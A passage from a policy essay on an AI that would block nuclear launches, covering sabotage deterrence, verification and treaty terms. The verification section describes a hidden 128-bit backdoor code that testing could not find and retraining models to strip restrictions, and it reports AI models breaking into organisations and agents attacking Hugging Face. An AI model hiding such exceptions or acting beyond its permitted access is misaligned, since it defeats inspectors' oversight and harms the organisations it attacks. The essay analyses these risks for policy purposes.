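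Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how they would keep such a contest under control. States would begin with mild interference and escalate in steps that everyone understood. They would discuss which kinds of work would provoke an attack, and let each other see enough to avoid panic. The main forbidden activity would be a fully automated cycle of AI systems designing their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and because security at most AI companies is poor.

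They also answer their critics:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, since a state that stops its own project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project down, make it more expensive and push it towards less dangerous methods.
- David Abecassis argues that automated AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. The reply is that most projections give months or years, and that rivals could agree on earlier warning signs.
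- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation does, partly because the victim might not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur.
- Rehman and colleagues, and separately Jason Ross Arnold, warn that states can see little of each other's progress and might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but think that it comes from the race itself, with or without their proposal.

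The last reply is only partly convincing. A race would be dangerous anyway, but a doctrine that treats early sabotage as normal could make a mistaken attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

A project to build a blocking AI would be an obvious target for sabotage by rival nuclear-armed states, because its success would disable their nuclear weapons. The builders could say that the AI was neutral, but to outsiders it would look much like an AI for disarming one side. Rivals would also have a reason to act before the block began, while they still had nuclear arsenals that would make the builders hesitate to retaliate severely.

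Rivals could also use the threat of attack to bargain, offering to leave the project alone if the builder let their own engineers in. Rehman's objection assumes that the builder can only stop or lose everything, but under this deal it would keep most of the benefit by sharing control. This is perhaps the most likely way for one country's project to lead to a block that other states consent to, and it requires the builder to leave its data centres open to attack during the talks.

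### Whether anyone could check the AI

Engineers from every nuclear state would want to confirm that the AI stopped every state's weapons equally and did nothing else. Tests with practice missiles would not find a hidden exception. If the AI let a launch through only after receiving a secret code of 128 binary digits, there would be more than 10^38 possible codes, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

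The engineers would have to look inside the AI instead. Patell and Guest write that when a state promises to limit its AI, a rival would need to know both that the disclosed systems will behave as promised and that the state has no secret ones. The tools for checking the disclosed systems are still at an early stage. A state also has reasons to hide how its AI works. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to drop its restrictions, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had changed it since they last looked. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking most of the world's large computers.

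An AI that improves itself would be even harder to check, because it might be neutral today but help design a successor that is not. The builders could prevent it from changing, but then they might be unable to correct a mistake, and a state that had found a way past the AI could keep using that method.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, and in August OpenAI published a report on an attack its agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. A nuclear state would need far better evidence of reliability than now exists before it let a similar system control its weapons.

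A simpler AI would be easier to trust. Patell and Guest compare two kinds of constraint on weapons. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides would try to deceive it, whereas a weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area only has to determine its location. By the same reasoning, a complete block would be easier to check than a quota or an exception for survival, because engineers would only have to confirm that nothing could ever be launched. A quota or an exception would leave more deterrence in place, but it would rely on judgements that no outsider could easily verify.

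Rivals might also avoid depending on one AI. India and Pakistan could each build the locks for the other's missiles, so that each trusted its own work. Nuclear states already put electronic locks on many of their weapons to prevent unauthorised use, though they hold the codes themselves. But an engineer who installs a lock on a missile learns where the missile is and how it works. If the arrangement broke down, both countries would know much better how to destroy each other's forces.

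### Terms that might win consent

A simultaneous start would deal with the complaint that ruined the Baruch Plan. Engineers would install the AI in all nine nuclear-armed countries, leave it switched off and then turn it on everywhere at once, so no state would be unable to fire while a rival still could. But the builders could not introduce it gradually and correct mistakes as they went, and the first full test would come only when every country was already relying on it. Any government that wanted to delay could claim that its part was not ready. While the AI was switched off, every state would also have time to study it and look for a way round it.

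Joint control would make it harder for one country to misuse the AI, but much would depend on how many governments had to agree to switch it off. If any one of the nine nuclear-armed states could do so, and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the block would have about a 17 per cent chance of ending each year. If all nine had to agree, the block would be very stable, but a single government could keep it in place even if the AI began to exceed its mandate. A majority of five would be a reasonable compromise if governments made such decisions independently, but they do not, and the United States, Britain, France and Israel would need only one more vote if they acted together.

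Security guarantees would matter most to Pakistan and North Korea, and both would have reason to doubt them. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia broke the promise in 2014, and the other two sent help but not troops. A stronger guarantee would lift the block automatically for a state under invasion. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. European governments used this rule in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Lifting the nuclear block automatically would not require such recognition, but it would make nuclear war possible again just when a war had started.

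The builders could also leave something valuable where others could seize it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it broke its word. This would not make the block less reliable. But it might not be enough, because a state that could dominate the world might not miss the chips, or might take them back by force.

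A trial period would let governments withdraw if the block worked badly. They might accept it for five years, or begin with a block that covered only accidents and false alarms and extend it later. Five years without a nuclear war would be weak evidence that the block worked. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, there is a nearly 99 per cent chance of getting through five years without one even if the AI did not work at all. Governments would learn more about whether the AI kept to its mandate and whether conventional attacks became more common. During the trial, states would have to keep their weapons ready and their crews trained, and those crews would be looking for faults in the AI. A state with a stronger army than its rivals might behave well only until the block became permanent.

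For most governments, the important term would be a way to revoke the block, which would protect them if the AI went wrong. It would also be the block's weakest point, because hackers would concentrate on it and a state that could revoke the block for itself alone would have the world's only usable nuclear weapons. A delay of several months before revocation took effect would give other governments time to react and make revocation useless to a country that was losing a war. North Korea would therefore want a short delay, and the countries its missiles can reach would want a long one.
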